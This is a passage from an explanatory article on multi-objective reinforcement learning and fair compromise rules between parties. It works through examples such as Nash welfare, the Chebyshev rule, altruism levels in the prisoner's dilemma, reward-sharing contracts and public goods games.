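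The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The rewards received so far can take so many values that Peng and colleagues round them down to multiples of a number α. The running time includes a factor of (T/α)^d for T steps and d parties. With 100 steps and α = 1, this factor is 10,000 for two parties and 10 billion for five. For a smooth welfare function and a small enough α, the result is provably close to the best possible.

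They tested the method on a larger taxi problem with 100 steps, in which each party had its own queue of passengers. These are the average scores for two of the welfare functions:

| Parties | Nash welfare: tracking rewards | Nash welfare: best other method | Smallest return: tracking rewards | Smallest return: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 6.41 | 3.00 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
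| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 1.70 | 0.00 |

The advantage in Nash welfare is clear for any number of parties, but with two or three parties, alternating between policies that each serve one party gave a higher minimum return. An exact optimum couldn't score lower on the measure it maximises, so the approximation or the test set-up must explain those results. The test problems were also deterministic, and if the policy is too, every run is the same and the two criteria agree. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about fairness when outcomes depend on chance.

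In the 2025 experiments by Siddique and colleagues, adding past rewards alone raised average hypervolume by about 20% in the resource-gathering task. In the other two tasks the gains were 5% or less, well within the variation between runs.

An ordinary agent needs rewards only while it learns, but *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent whose policy depends on accumulated rewards has to keep receiving them in use. This is easy if the rewards are counts of fruit, but not if they are people's satisfaction, which somebody would have to measure for as long as the agent runs. A party would also get more by under-reporting what it had received.

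### When the parties hold different beliefs

So far, both parties have agreed on the probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties who choose a policy for a shared machine but disagree about what it will observe. Each knows the other's beliefs and has already taken them into account. Pareto optimality has its usual meaning, except that each party calculates its expected return using its own beliefs.

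If the machine may randomise, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the two expected returns. Suppose the machine first makes an observation o and then acts. The part of the weighted sum that depends on what it does after o is

w × P₁(o) × E₁[return₁ | o] + (1 − w) × P₂(o) × E₂[return₂ | o],

where P₁ and E₁ are the probabilities and expectations according to the first party, and P₂ and E₂ those of the second. After observing o, the machine should therefore act as if the parties' weights were w × P₁(o) and (1 − w) × P₂(o). Each party's weight is multiplied by the probability that party gave to what happened. The same multiplication applies at every later observation, so priority moves towards the party whose beliefs predict better. If the parties share the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor and their ratio stays fixed.

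In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. The robot can in effect settle a bet between them by giving the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy and only 20 from splitting the cake, so both prefer the bet.

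No fixed weight can produce this policy. With a weight between 1/3 and 2/3 on Alice's return, the robot splits the cake whatever colour it sees. Below 1/3 it gives Bob everything, and above 2/3 it gives Alice everything. Critch proves that every policy based on a fixed weight, including those that break ties at 1/3 or 2/3 by colour, is worse than the bet for at least one of Alice and Bob. If the weights start equal and can shift, seeing red changes their ratio to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour, so the robot gives her the whole cake.

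The weights can shift a lot even when the parties disagree only slightly. If one party gives each observation a probability of 60% and the other gives it 50%, twenty such observations turn equal weights into about 97% and 3%. In the orchard, a single observation can change which policy the agent follows. With w = 0.4, the agent follows C. If it then sees something to which its own side gave a probability of 60% and the neighbour 40%, the weights become equal, and it switches to A.

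Critch accepts that it is somewhat counterintuitive to reward a party for good predictions by paying more attention to its interests. The argument for it is that both parties would otherwise turn down a policy that each expects to be better. But the parties can't both be right. If red and green are equally likely, the bet gives Alice and Bob 15 each on average, while splitting the cake would have given them 20 each. Every run of the bet is also as unequal as possible, with returns of (30, 0) or (0, 30), so its Nash welfare is zero by the per-run criterion. Trusting the parties' judgement is a reason for a designer to allow the bet, but a designer who is responsible for what they actually receive has a reason to refuse it.

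The theorem has other limits. It gives no way to choose the initial weights. It also assumes that the machine has access to each party's beliefs, though Critch notes that parties may have an incentive to misreport them. If Alice thinks Bob knows something she doesn't, she should update her beliefs or bargain for his information before she bets against him.

The outcome of a compromise rule can depend on whether the designer fixes a plan at the start or fixes priorities that the robot reapplies as it learns more. Maximizing Nash welfare once at the start, using the returns each party expects, selects the bet because 27 × 27 is greater than 20 × 20. Maximizing it again after the robot has seen red splits the cake. Only a fixed weight gave the same answer at the start and on arrival when the parties shared beliefs and a discount factor. When their beliefs differ, applying the same weight after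 every observation can leave both parties with lower expected returns than they could have had.

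## Whether other self-interested agents keep to the compromise

A compromise can also fail because the other agents don't follow it. A game theorist would object that a compromise is worth little if a self-interested agent gains by leaving it. Suppose the agent and its neighbour in the orchard can each cooperate, by leaving some fruit to seed new trees, or defect, by stripping every tree within reach. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1.

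| Agent / neighbour | Payoffs | Regrets | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Cooperate / defect | (1, 4) | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Defect / cooperate | (4, 1) | (0, 3) | 3 |
| Defect / defect | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 2 |

The ideal vector is (4, 4), and the Chebyshev rule, total payoff and Nash welfare all select mutual cooperation. But mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because each agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Two agents that pursue only their own payoffs therefore both defect and get (2, 2).

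The objection is weaker if the two agents meet repeatedly. Suppose each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Defecting raises an agent's reward by 1 in that round and lowers it by 1 in every later round, so cooperation is stable if γ is at least 0.5. This only works if each agent can see what the other did, and defecting in every round is still an equilibrium.

### Cooperating with a defector

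An agent could also apply the Chebyshev rule independently to its own payoff and the neighbour's, taking the neighbour's action as given. If the neighbour defects, the agent can choose between (1, 4) and (2, 2), so the ideal vector is (2, 4). Cooperating leaves regrets of (1, 0) and defecting leaves (0, 2), so the agent cooperates with a defector and gets the worst payoff in the game. It also cooperates with a cooperator, so a neighbour that knows which rule the agent uses will defect and get 4. If the agent may randomise, it cooperates two thirds of the time, and a defector still gets 3.33 on average while the agent gets 1.33.

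Range scaling doesn't help. When there are only two actions and neither dominates the other, each is best for one party and worst for the other. The scaled regrets are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the actions always tie. Perny and Weng's small ε term can't break the tie, because both pairs add up to 1. An agent that may randomise picks each action with probability 1/2, whether it faces a cooperator or a defector.

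The agent does better if it keeps (4, 4) as the ideal vector whatever the neighbour does. Against a defector, its largest regret is then 3 if it cooperates and 2 if it defects, so it defects. Against a cooperator, the figures are 1 and 3, so it cooperates. The unscaled rule reciprocates in this way in every symmetric prisoner's dilemma, because the agent's regret includes what it loses when the neighbour defects. The agent must see or predict what the neighbour will do. Two such agents can also get stuck in mutual defection, since each defects as long as the other does.

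### How much altruism is enough

With a fixed weight on the other party's payoff, one can calculate how much concern for others makes cooperation stable. Suppose each agent maximises

own payoff + α × other's payoff.

If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3α and defecting is worth 4 + α. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if α is at least 0.5. In general, the condition is

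α ≥ (T − R) / (R − S),

which compares what a defector gains with what its partner loses. The altruism level of a game is the smallest α at which the socially best outcome becomes an equilibrium, so it is 0.5 here.

This calculation assumes that both agents have the same α. Above 0.5, cooperating is better even against a defector, because it yields 1 + 4α rather than 2 + 2α. An agent with α = 0.6 therefore cooperates with a selfish agent and gets 1, while the selfish agent gets 4. This means that two owners who choose α for their agents face the original dilemma again. If both choose 0.6, each agent earns 3, but either owner can raise its own agent's payoff to 4 by choosing 0 instead. The altruism level measures how much concern for others cooperation requires, but owners have no incentive to give their agents that much.

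The measure can also be too strict. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, introduced an earlier version that adds a fraction of everyone's total payoff to each player's own, and found that no finite fraction is enough in the tragedy of the commons. Suppose two fishers each earn their catch times (1 − total catch). When their total earnings are at the maximum, a fisher who takes slightly more gains from it and barely reduces the total. Any fisher who favours itself at all will therefore take more, so only α = 1 gives exactly the best outcome. But selfish fishers still earn 89% of the best total, and fishers with α = 0.5 earn 98%.

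### Using logarithms instead

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replace the payoffs with their logarithms, so that each agent maximises

log(own payoff) + α × log(other's payoff).

At α = 1, both agents maximise Nash welfare. The condition for mutual cooperation becomes

α ≥ (log T − log R) / (log R − log S),

which is log(4/3) / log 3, or about 0.26. This is only about half the altruism required before.

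However, the result with logarithms depends on where zero is set. Adding 10 to every payoff changes nobody's gains or losses, so the altruism level without logarithms stays at 0.5, but the level with logarithms rises to log(14/13) / log(13/11), or about 0.44.

| Added to every payoff | Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium | Mutual defection is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | for any α above 0 | for any α |
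| 0 | from 0.26 | up to 1 |
| 10 | from 0.44 | up to 0.56 |
| 100 | from 0.49 | up to 0.51 |
| Any constant, without logarithms | from 0.5 | up to 0.5 |

The first row matters because Xu and colleagues' definition subtracts the lowest payoff in the game before taking logarithms, but their theorem uses the original payoffs. Under the definition, a lone cooperator's payoff becomes 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity, so even the slightest concern for the other party prevents defection. A designer who uses this measure needs a payoff scale with a meaningful zero, as with Nash welfare.

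Logarithms make an agent harder to exploit. Cooperating with a defector halves the agent's own payoff, from 2 to 1, and doubles the defector's, from 2 to 4. With logarithms, this is worthwhile only if α is at least 1. Defecting against a cooperator raises the agent's payoff by a third and cuts the other's by two thirds. An agent with α = 0.5 therefore cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. However, mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) sets a stricter standard, under which cooperating must be best whatever the others do. With logarithms and the original payoffs, this would require α above 1, so each agent would have to care more about the other than about itself.

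### Learning with the logarithmic objective

Xu and colleagues extend this objective to Markov games by replacing each payoff with a party's expected return. When an agent updates its policy, it scores an action by

Σⱼ cⱼ × (advantage of the action for party j) / (expected return of party j),

where cⱼ is 1 for the agent itself and α for everyone else. The advantage is how much better the action is for that party than the policy's average. Dividing by the expected return makes help for the worst-off count most. One extra apple for an agent that expects 2 counts five times as much as one for an agent that expects 10. They put this score into two standard actor-critic algorithms, A2C and PPO, and gave each agent its own networks.

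In tests on the river-cleaning game Clean Up, with seven agents and 100-step episodes, agents using the PPO version of the method at α = 1 collected about 120 apples per episode by the end of training. When agents were trained to maximise the total number of apples, they collected only about 40. Only two of them learned to harvest, which gave a Gini coefficient near 0.8 (0 means that every agent gets the same).

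Agents that maximise the total should in principle collect at least as many apples as any others, so their low score must reflect a failure to learn. Xu and colleagues suggest that the cause was the credit assignment problem, and that dividing by expected returns eased it by reducing the influence of other agents' rewards. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the logarithmic objective being easier to learn than for its being a better compromise.

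When Xu and colleagues varied α, the PPO agents collected the most apples at 0.7. They collected fewer at 0.2, where they had little reason to clean, and the fewest at 1. The Gini coefficient was between about 0.05 and 0.2 throughout. In the A2C version, 0.5 was best, but training was very unstable. These values are not altruism levels, because nobody checked whether an agent could gain by switching to a selfish policy while the others kept theirs. Xu and colleagues have no proof that their algorithms converge to an equilibrium, and they acknowledge that apples regrew too quickly for seven agents to create real scarcity.

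### Sharing rewards by contract

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) look for the threshold in such games directly. Their agents agree in advance that each will keep a share s of its rewards and divide the rest equally among the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, the largest s that supports cooperation is 2/3. At that share, a lone defector keeps two thirds of its own payoff of 4 and receives a third of the other agent's payoff of 1. Its total is 3, the same as under mutual cooperation. Each agent gives the other's payoff half the weight of its own, so this share is equivalent to the altruism level of 0.5.

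In a Markov game, the threshold is estimated by training agents selfishly at first, then continuing to train them as s, the share of its own reward each agent keeps, falls step by step. Starting from selfish policies makes the test harder because the agents have to abandon behaviour that used to earn them reward. The threshold is the largest s at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best total found. In one game with seven agents, the average total was 295 when each kept 33% of its reward and 540 when each kept 29%. Lower shares brought no further improvement. At 29%, an agent gives each of the others' rewards 0.4 times the weight of its own. Each setting had only five training runs, and the results at the higher shares varied widely.

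They also found that in Commons Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents managed the apples well in every run, but groups of five to seven ate all the apples and none grew back. An agent that takes too many apples keeps all of them but shares the loss of future apples with the group, and its share of that loss shrinks as the group grows.

A contract can solve the problem of who has to be altruistic. If the exchange takes effect only when both parties sign, refusing leads to mutual defection and a payoff of 2, while signing leads to 3, so neither gains by refusing. But somebody must enforce the contract, and the rewards must be transferable, which usually rules out comfort and safety but not fruit.

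The contract can also be tailored to the game. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* compares two three-player prisoner's dilemmas. In both, each player must give away two fifths of its reward if everyone shares equally. If transfers can be unequal, no player in the cyclical game has to give away more than a quarter.

### When each agent has several objectives

Agents may also keep their objectives separate rather than combine them with a known α. For this case, *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the Pareto-Nash equilibrium. This is a joint policy in which no agent can improve one of its objectives without worsening another by changing only its own policy. The idea goes back to work by Blackwell and Shapley in the 1950s, according to *On Existence, Mixtures, Computation and Efficiency in Multi-objective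 Games* (2018).

Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma has two objectives, its own payoff and the other's. All four outcomes are then Pareto-Nash equilibria, because an agent that switches to defecting gains at the other's expense, and an agent that switches to cooperating helps the other at its own expense. The Pareto-Nash concept therefore doesn't help anyone choose among them.

Lin and colleagues explain this by proving that the Pareto-Nash equilibria are exactly the ordinary equilibria that arise when each agent maximises some weighted sum of its objectives, with every weight positive. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates if the weight w on its own payoff is below 2/3 and defects if it is above. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable if both agents have weights below 2/3, and if only one does, the other exploits it. The set of Pareto-Nash equilibria shows which outcomes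 could be stable when the agents' weights are unknown, but it doesn't show that a compromise is stable among agents that care mostly about themselves. The theorem also guarantees that at least one Pareto-Nash equilibrium exists if the agents may randomise.

Lin and colleagues also propose a learning method in which the agents first explore without using any weights, then compute an equilibrium for whatever weights someone specifies. They measured how much either of two agents could gain by changing its policy alone, because policies with high average utility may "collapse under rational opponents". In a game where two predators share the reward for a capture but pay their own movement costs, the larger of the two agents' gains averaged 10.5 under their method and about 26 under four alternatives. Average utility was 19.2 under their method and at most 4.4 under the alternatives. Their method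 did clearly better, but a gain of 10.5 is still more than half the average utility, so the policies it found were far from stable. The agents' objectives in this game were captures and movement costs, not each other's welfare.

### Games without an equilibrium

If agents apply a non-linear function to their average payoff vectors, there may be no Nash equilibrium. Suppose two agents each choose left or right and both receive the same vector: (4, 0) if both choose left, (0, 4) if both choose right and (2, 2) if they differ. The first agent scores a vector by the sum of its squared entries, so it prefers extremes. The second scores it by their product, so it prefers balance. The first agent therefore wants their choices to match, while the second wants them to differ.

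With ordinary payoffs, both agents would toss coins, and neither could gain by changing. Here, no pair of strategies is stable. If the second agent tosses a fair coin, the first can always choose left and get (3, 1) on average, which scores 10. If it also tosses a coin, it gets (2, 2), which scores 8. But once the first always chooses left, the second prefers right, and the first then wants to switch.

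This problem is less serious for compromise rules than it sounds, because the example depends on an agent that prefers either of two extremes to a mixture of them. Nash welfare, max-min welfare and the unscaled Chebyshev rule never rank a mixture below both of the vectors being mixed. A one-step game in which every agent applies one of these rules to average payoffs therefore has an equilibrium, by a standard extension of Nash's theorem. An equilibrium also always exists under the per-run criterion, because each outcome then gives each agent a single score. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) warns that the two criteria may have no equilibria in common, so a compromise that is stable under one may not be under the other.

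### What communication changes

Agents can sometimes do better by taking turns, but they have to coordinate. *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* (Röpke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which both agents get (10, 2) if both choose A, (2, 10) if both choose B and (0, 0) if they differ. Each agent's score is the product of its average payoffs on the two objectives. If both always choose A, each scores 20. If they alternate between A and B together, each averages (6, 6) and scores 36. Neither gains by leaving the cycle, because they would then sometimes get (0, 0). If each tossed its own coin to choose, they would match only half the time, average (3, 3) and score 9.

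Röpke and colleagues tested several ways of communicating in five small games. In each round, one agent announced what it preferred to play and the other responded, and they then switched roles. Agents that wanted to cooperate learned faster with communication, and self-interested agents sometimes settled into cycles. In a related master's thesis, *Communication in Multi-Objective Games*, Röpke (2021) found that communication made little difference in games that had Nash equilibria but helped the agents settle on a compromise in games without one.

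Announcing an action helps agents that want the same outcome, but it doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma because it doesn't remove the gain from defecting. The neighbour's best response is to defect whether the agent commits to cooperating or defecting, so a self-interested agent that moves first also defects.

### Private weights

The neighbour may not know how much the agent cares about it. Li, Luo and colleagues argue in *Achieving Equilibrium Under Utility Heterogeneity* that agents must either observe one another's utility functions or have a model of them to reach a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each agent does as well as it can given its beliefs about what the others want. Their first theorem is that this equilibrium concept does not apply if each agent knows only that the others' weights are uniformly distributed.

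As stated, this conflicts with the standard theory of Bayesian games, in which it is enough for agents to know the distribution of each other's weights. A counterexample is a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent privately draws its weight w uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent with w below 2/3 does best to cooperate whatever the other does, and one with w above 2/3 does best to defect. Each therefore cooperates with probability 2/3, and neither could do better, although neither knows the other's weight.

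An agent's beliefs about the other agent matter more when its best action depends on what the other does. For example, an agent with α = 0.5 that uses logarithms and averages its score over possible outcomes cooperates only if it estimates that the other is at least 57% likely to cooperate. That estimate requires some idea of the other's preferences, but a distribution based on past encounters could be enough.

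Li and colleagues have a better case about learning. An agent's training is less stable if other agents change their behaviour for reasons it can't observe. In their method, a central critic receives every agent's observations, actions and weights during training, and each agent later acts using only its own observations and weights. This requires the weights to depend on what the agent observes, as when a traveller who is running late cares more about punctuality than about price. Li and colleagues report that access to everyone's weights improved performance in their experiments. But self-interested owners may not want to reveal their agents' weights, even during training.

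### Which trade-offs get copied

An unstable compromise can also disappear gradually, if people copy the agents that do well and discard the rest. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. All copies of the agent face the same situation. In each generation the environment rewards one of the two actions, and only the copies that took it reproduce.

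Suppose the environment rewards the task 80% of the time. A single copy has the best chance of success if it always chooses the task. But if all the copies do that, they all disappear the first time the environment rewards conduct. If a share f of the copies chooses the task, the population's long-run growth rate is, apart from a constant,

0.8 × log f + 0.2 × log(1 − f),

which is highest at f = 0.8. If each successful copy produces two new ones, the population then grows by about 21% per generation, whereas an even split produces no growth at all. The formula is the logarithm of Nash welfare with unequal weights, where the two "parties" are the two kinds of generation. Nobody chose it for its fairness. It appears because population growth multiplies from one generation to the next.

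Brennan and colleagues compare this ideal with fixed weights on task and conduct. With fixed weights, a valuable enough task outweighs any rule. In their numerical example, humans never reward breaking the rule when the conduct stakes are 2.5, but even with the best fixed weights, the agent breaks it more than half the time once the task stakes exceed 3.4. An agent that instead learns how often humans reward each action in each situation avoids this problem, but later training can change its behaviour. If it starts with no preference and sees humans reward conduct 98 times in a row, it then chooses the task with probability 1%. After another 98 rounds in which humans reward only the task, that probability returns to 50%.

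In their model, the environment determines which action is rewarded regardless of what the copies do, so the model doesn't show whether concern for another agent would survive. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator against any opponent. If agents meet at random and reproduce in proportion to their own payoffs, the share of cooperators falls from 50% to 40%, 30% and 21% over three generations. If agents meet only their own kind, cooperators earn 3 and defectors 2, so cooperators spread. Cooperators also spread if each group contains only one kind and a designer copies whole groups according to their total payoff. Which agents survive therefore depends on who meets whom and on what people reward when choosing which agents to copy.

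### When one designer controls every agent

Deviation isn't a concern if one designer controls all the agents, because they follow whatever joint policy the designer picks, including mutual cooperation. For example, a company that runs every robot in its warehouse doesn't need to reject a joint policy just because a selfish robot would gain by deviating. Its robots won't deviate, so rejecting mutual cooperation would only reduce the payoffs from (3, 3) to (2, 2). The rules for choosing a compromise still apply. Training each robot on its own reward would bring the dilemma back, but the designer can avoid this by training them all on the same objective.

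To ensure that a compromise is kept, a designer must control everyone whose behaviour affects the outcome. Two delivery companies can each coordinate their own robots perfectly and still compete for the same loading bays, and each decides whether to keep to any compromise between them. Similarly, if the neighbour is a person who discovers that the agent always leaves fruit, that person can take more of it, however carefully the agent is designed. A designer who controls only one side needs to know how the other will respond before choosing a compromise. If the other side may defect, an agent that reciprocates or a contract that both sides must sign is safer than an agent that cooperates unconditionally.

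## Where the rules have been used

Researchers have tried these rules mostly in simulated games and planning problems. In some of these, the vector has separate entries for an agent's own gain and for fairness, or for different people's objectives. In others, every entry is an objective of the same owner, such as a network operator's speed and energy use. Success with one owner's objectives is little evidence that a rule handles compromises between people well, because an owner who gives up some speed gets the energy savings, while a neighbour who gives up fruit gets nothing from the agent's larger harvest.

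### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game simulations of *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, the proposer can offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the sum, and the responder chooses which of these amounts is the least it will accept. Of each player's two tables of estimates, one tracks its own payoff and the other tracks a reward r that both players receive whenever their payoffs are equal. A player usually takes the action with the highest value of

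(1 − ω) × payoff estimate + ω × fairness estimate.

The researchers compared this fixed-weight rule with players that used only the payoff table (ω = 0). Those players already chose the equal split about 85% of the time. Raising ω or r increased the share of equal offers to nearly 100%.

Responders reacted less predictably. They mostly insisted on half when ω was low, would accept 0.3 when it was intermediate, and insisted on half again when it was high. The researchers call the middle range "forgiving". By then, the proposer offers 0.3 only by accident, when it explores at random. If the responder accepts such an offer, it gets a payoff of 0.3 and no fairness reward. If it refuses, both players get nothing, which counts as equal and earns r. With r = 0.2, and ignoring later rounds, the two responses are worth the following:

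| Weight on fairness (ω) | Accepting 0.3 | Refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Refusing becomes better than accepting once ω exceeds 0.6. This fits the simulations, in which responders were forgiving at ω = 0.5 but not at 0.8. At ω = 0.2, they insisted on half even though accepting less was worth more in the short run, probably because proposers still made low offers on purpose and refusals taught them to offer more.

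The table also shows that the fairness reward is flawed, because destroying the whole sum earns as much as splitting it. When ω was close to 1, responders chose all three thresholds about equally often, including the one that made them refuse an equal split. A second entry based on the other player's payoff would not have this flaw, because a refusal leaves the other player with nothing.

In another version, only the responder cared about fairness. The proposer maximised its own payoff and observed only its own last offer, instead of both players' last actions. At low values of ω and r both players settled on 0.3, and at higher values they settled on the equal split. A responder that cares about fairness can therefore make a selfish proposer behave fairly, but only because it can refuse offers. The neighbour in the orchard cannot do this if the agent can strip the trees without its consent.

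Limiting what the proposer observed had a larger effect than adding the fairness objective. When payoff was the players' only objective, the limit cut equal splits from about 85% to almost none. Adding the fairness objective to the original version raised equal offers by only about 15 percentage points.

### A public goods game

In *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) studied agents that either keep their coins or put them into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor f and divides it equally among all n players, including those who put nothing in. If f is between 1 and n, the game is a social dilemma in which keeping the coins counts as defecting.

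Each agent's value vector has two entries, its share of the pot and the coins it kept. The agent maximises

(return from the pot)^β + coins kept.

Orzan and colleagues interpret β as an attitude to risk, because the return from the pot depends on the other players and on f, which the agents may not know exactly. Agents with β above 1 are risk-seeking and those with β below 1 are risk-averse.

Suppose two players have four coins each and f is 1.5. If one contributes its coins, the other can contribute too and get 6 from the pot, or keep its 4 coins and get 3 from the pot. At β = 1, contributing scores 6 and keeping scores 7, so the second player keeps its coins. At β = 2, contributing scores 36 and keeping scores 13, so it contributes.

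In the experiments by Orzan and colleagues, groups of four agents drawn from a pool of 20 played ten rounds at a time, with f between 0.5 and 6.5. Baseline agents, with β = 1, maximised their ordinary payoff. Agents with β = 0.5 contributed little in any game, and agents with β of 2 or more contributed far more than the baseline agents. These results are averages over 20 runs.

Orzan and colleagues also added random errors to the value of f that agents observed. Baseline agents then contributed more in games where keeping the coins was the better choice, which the researchers attributed to learning many different games at once. When β varied slightly between agents around an average of 1, cooperation broke down at f = 3.5 and 6.5, but larger variation raised contributions in every game.

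More contributions do not necessarily mean a better compromise. Both entries in the vector are the agent's own income, so the vector leaves out the other players' welfare. At f = 0.5, every coin put into the pot loses half its value, and two players who both contribute end up with 2 each instead of 4. Yet at β = 3, the best response to a partner who contributes is to contribute too, which scores 8, compared with 5 for not contributing.

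The opposite mistake occurs with β = 0.5. With four players, four coins each and f = 6.5, a player gets 26 if everyone contributes and 23.5 if it alone keeps its coins. The scores for these outcomes are about 5.1 and 8.4, so the player keeps its coins and earns less. These examples involve no uncertainty, so β acts more as a preference about where the coins come from than as an attitude to risk.

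Which action scores higher under the rule also depends on the units and on how long the game lasts. At β = 2 and f = 0.5, a player whose partner contributes scores 4 for contributing and 5 for keeping its coins. If the two meet for ten identical rounds and the exponent applies to their totals, the scores are 400 and 140, so contributing becomes the better choice. This may help explain why the trained agents with β = 2 settled on neither action at f = 0.5, even though keeping their coins is the better choice in the analysis of a single round between two players.

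The training method averages the scores of possible outcomes instead of scoring the average outcome. Orzan and colleagues describe this average as a lower bound on the score they want, which is correct when β is below 1, but it is an upper bound when β is above 1. Their risk-seeking agents may therefore have had an extra reason to gamble on the pot.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a language model writes the agents' policy as a computer program for a game in which they collect apples and can fire beams at one another. After each attempt, the model receives the previous program and the average reward per agent. In one condition, it also receives scores for how fast the group collects apples, how equally the agents share the reward and how many stay out of fights.

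The instruction in both conditions is to maximise the reward per agent. All agents run the same program, so this amounts to maximising the group's total. The equality score may help the model notice what is going wrong, but it does not count towards the objective, so a slightly higher total is better even if one agent gets most of it. No agent can defect from the program, so the test resembles the case of one designer who controls everyone.

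### Regret in social dilemmas

No published experiment seems to apply a regret or ideal-vector rule to an agent's own reward and other agents' welfare in a learned social dilemma. Four arXiv searches in October 2026 found none, though one could exist elsewhere.

Each existing experiment lacks something that such a test would need. Perny and Weng tested the right kind of rule on grids, but with only one agent. O'Callaghan and Mannion used two agents, but their Wolfpack game was not a social dilemma. Xu and colleagues' agents faced a real conflict of interest but maximised logarithms of returns. Willis and colleagues judged outcomes by the unweighted sum of everyone's rewards.

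The nearest substitute is altruistic regret, which *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (2024) defines for an AI system that plays many rounds with each of various partners. This regret is the partner's payoff in the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is worst for the partner, minus what the partner actually earns, added up over all rounds. The goal is to keep the expected total low across the partners the system may meet. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) proposes the same goal for systems that talk with people.

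Altruistic regret is a learning regret, and its reference point can be far below the neighbour's ideal value. Suppose the agent and its neighbour get returns of (10, 2) if both choose A, (2, 8) if both choose C, and nothing if they choose differently. A and C are both Pareto-optimal equilibria, and A is the worse one for the neighbour, so if they always choose A, the agent's altruistic regret is zero even though the neighbour's ordinary regret is 6. Keeping altruistic regret low protects the neighbour from failures to coordinate, but it still allows an unequal agreement.

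The definition leaves out the system's own payoff because both papers assume that, in practical cooperation tasks, outcomes with low regret for the partner also have low regret for the system. This is plausible when the main difficulty is coordination, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which is not Pareto-optimal. If the reference equilibrium must be Pareto-optimal among all outcomes, no such equilibrium exists. If it only has to be Pareto-optimal among equilibria, mutual defection is the reference point, so a system that always defects against a defector has no altruistic regret.

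The approach accounts for the partner's reactions. A partner that misjudges what kind of agent it is dealing with may switch to a safe strategy, which can mean refusing to deal with the system again. The system therefore has to communicate its own type as well as learn about the partner. A test of the Chebyshev rule in a social dilemma would need to account for reactions in a similar way, because a neighbour that can leave or retaliate may change which policy is the best compromise.

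### Inventory and other planning problems

Ogryczak and colleagues (2013) select a policy by its weighted shortfalls from a reference point, and use the inventory and robot navigation problems to illustrate that the linear program is a feasible way to find it. These examples are evidence about computation and don't show whether anyone would prefer the policy to one chosen by another rule. Perny and colleagues likewise tested their methods for Lorenz dominance on randomly generated problems.

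Whether a balanced policy is worth its extra cost in an inventory problem depends on who bears each cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop can hold a small, medium or large stock. A small stock costs nothing to store but loses 10 in unmet orders, a large one costs 10 to store but loses nothing, and a medium one costs 6 to store and loses 6 in unmet orders. With a reference point of (0, 0), the Chebyshev rule selects the medium stock because its largest shortfall is 6, compared with 10 for the others, even though its total cost is 12 rather than 10.

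The medium stock is a poor choice if the shop's owner bears both costs. It costs 12 in total and either of the others costs 10, so the owner pays 2 extra for a balance that benefits nobody. But if the shop is a pharmacy and unmet orders leave patients without medicine, the two costs fall on different people. The plain sum is then the same whether the pharmacy or the patients bear the whole burden, and it may be reasonable to accept a total that is 2 higher to divide the burden between them.

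### Networks, security tests and cars

Mobile networks have to trade off objectives such as speed, delay and energy use many times a second. Demirel, Soldati and Wang (2026), in *From Intents to Actions*, describe a system from the network company Ericsson that lets an operator state its goals in ordinary language. It has three parts:

1. A language model turns the operator's request into a list of objectives and constraints.
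2. An optimiser searches for weights on the objectives that best meet the request, using results from the network to decide which weights to try next.
3. A controller trained for the whole range of weights runs the network with the weights it is given.

The controller may act in under a millisecond, while the optimiser adjusts the weights over hundreds of milliseconds or longer until the network meets its targets. Nobody therefore has to decide in advance how much energy a unit of speed is worth.

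The search can still miss good compromises, because the controller learns only policies that are best for some fixed weights. Suppose the orchard agent's owner wants the agent to get the highest return possible while leaving the neighbour with at least 4. B meets this request and gives the agent 6, but fixed weights lead only to A, which leaves the neighbour with 2, or to C, which leaves the agent with 2. The optimiser would have to choose C, unless it changed the weights from season to season. Following A in two seasons out of three and C in the third would give the neighbour 4 on average and the agent about 7.3.

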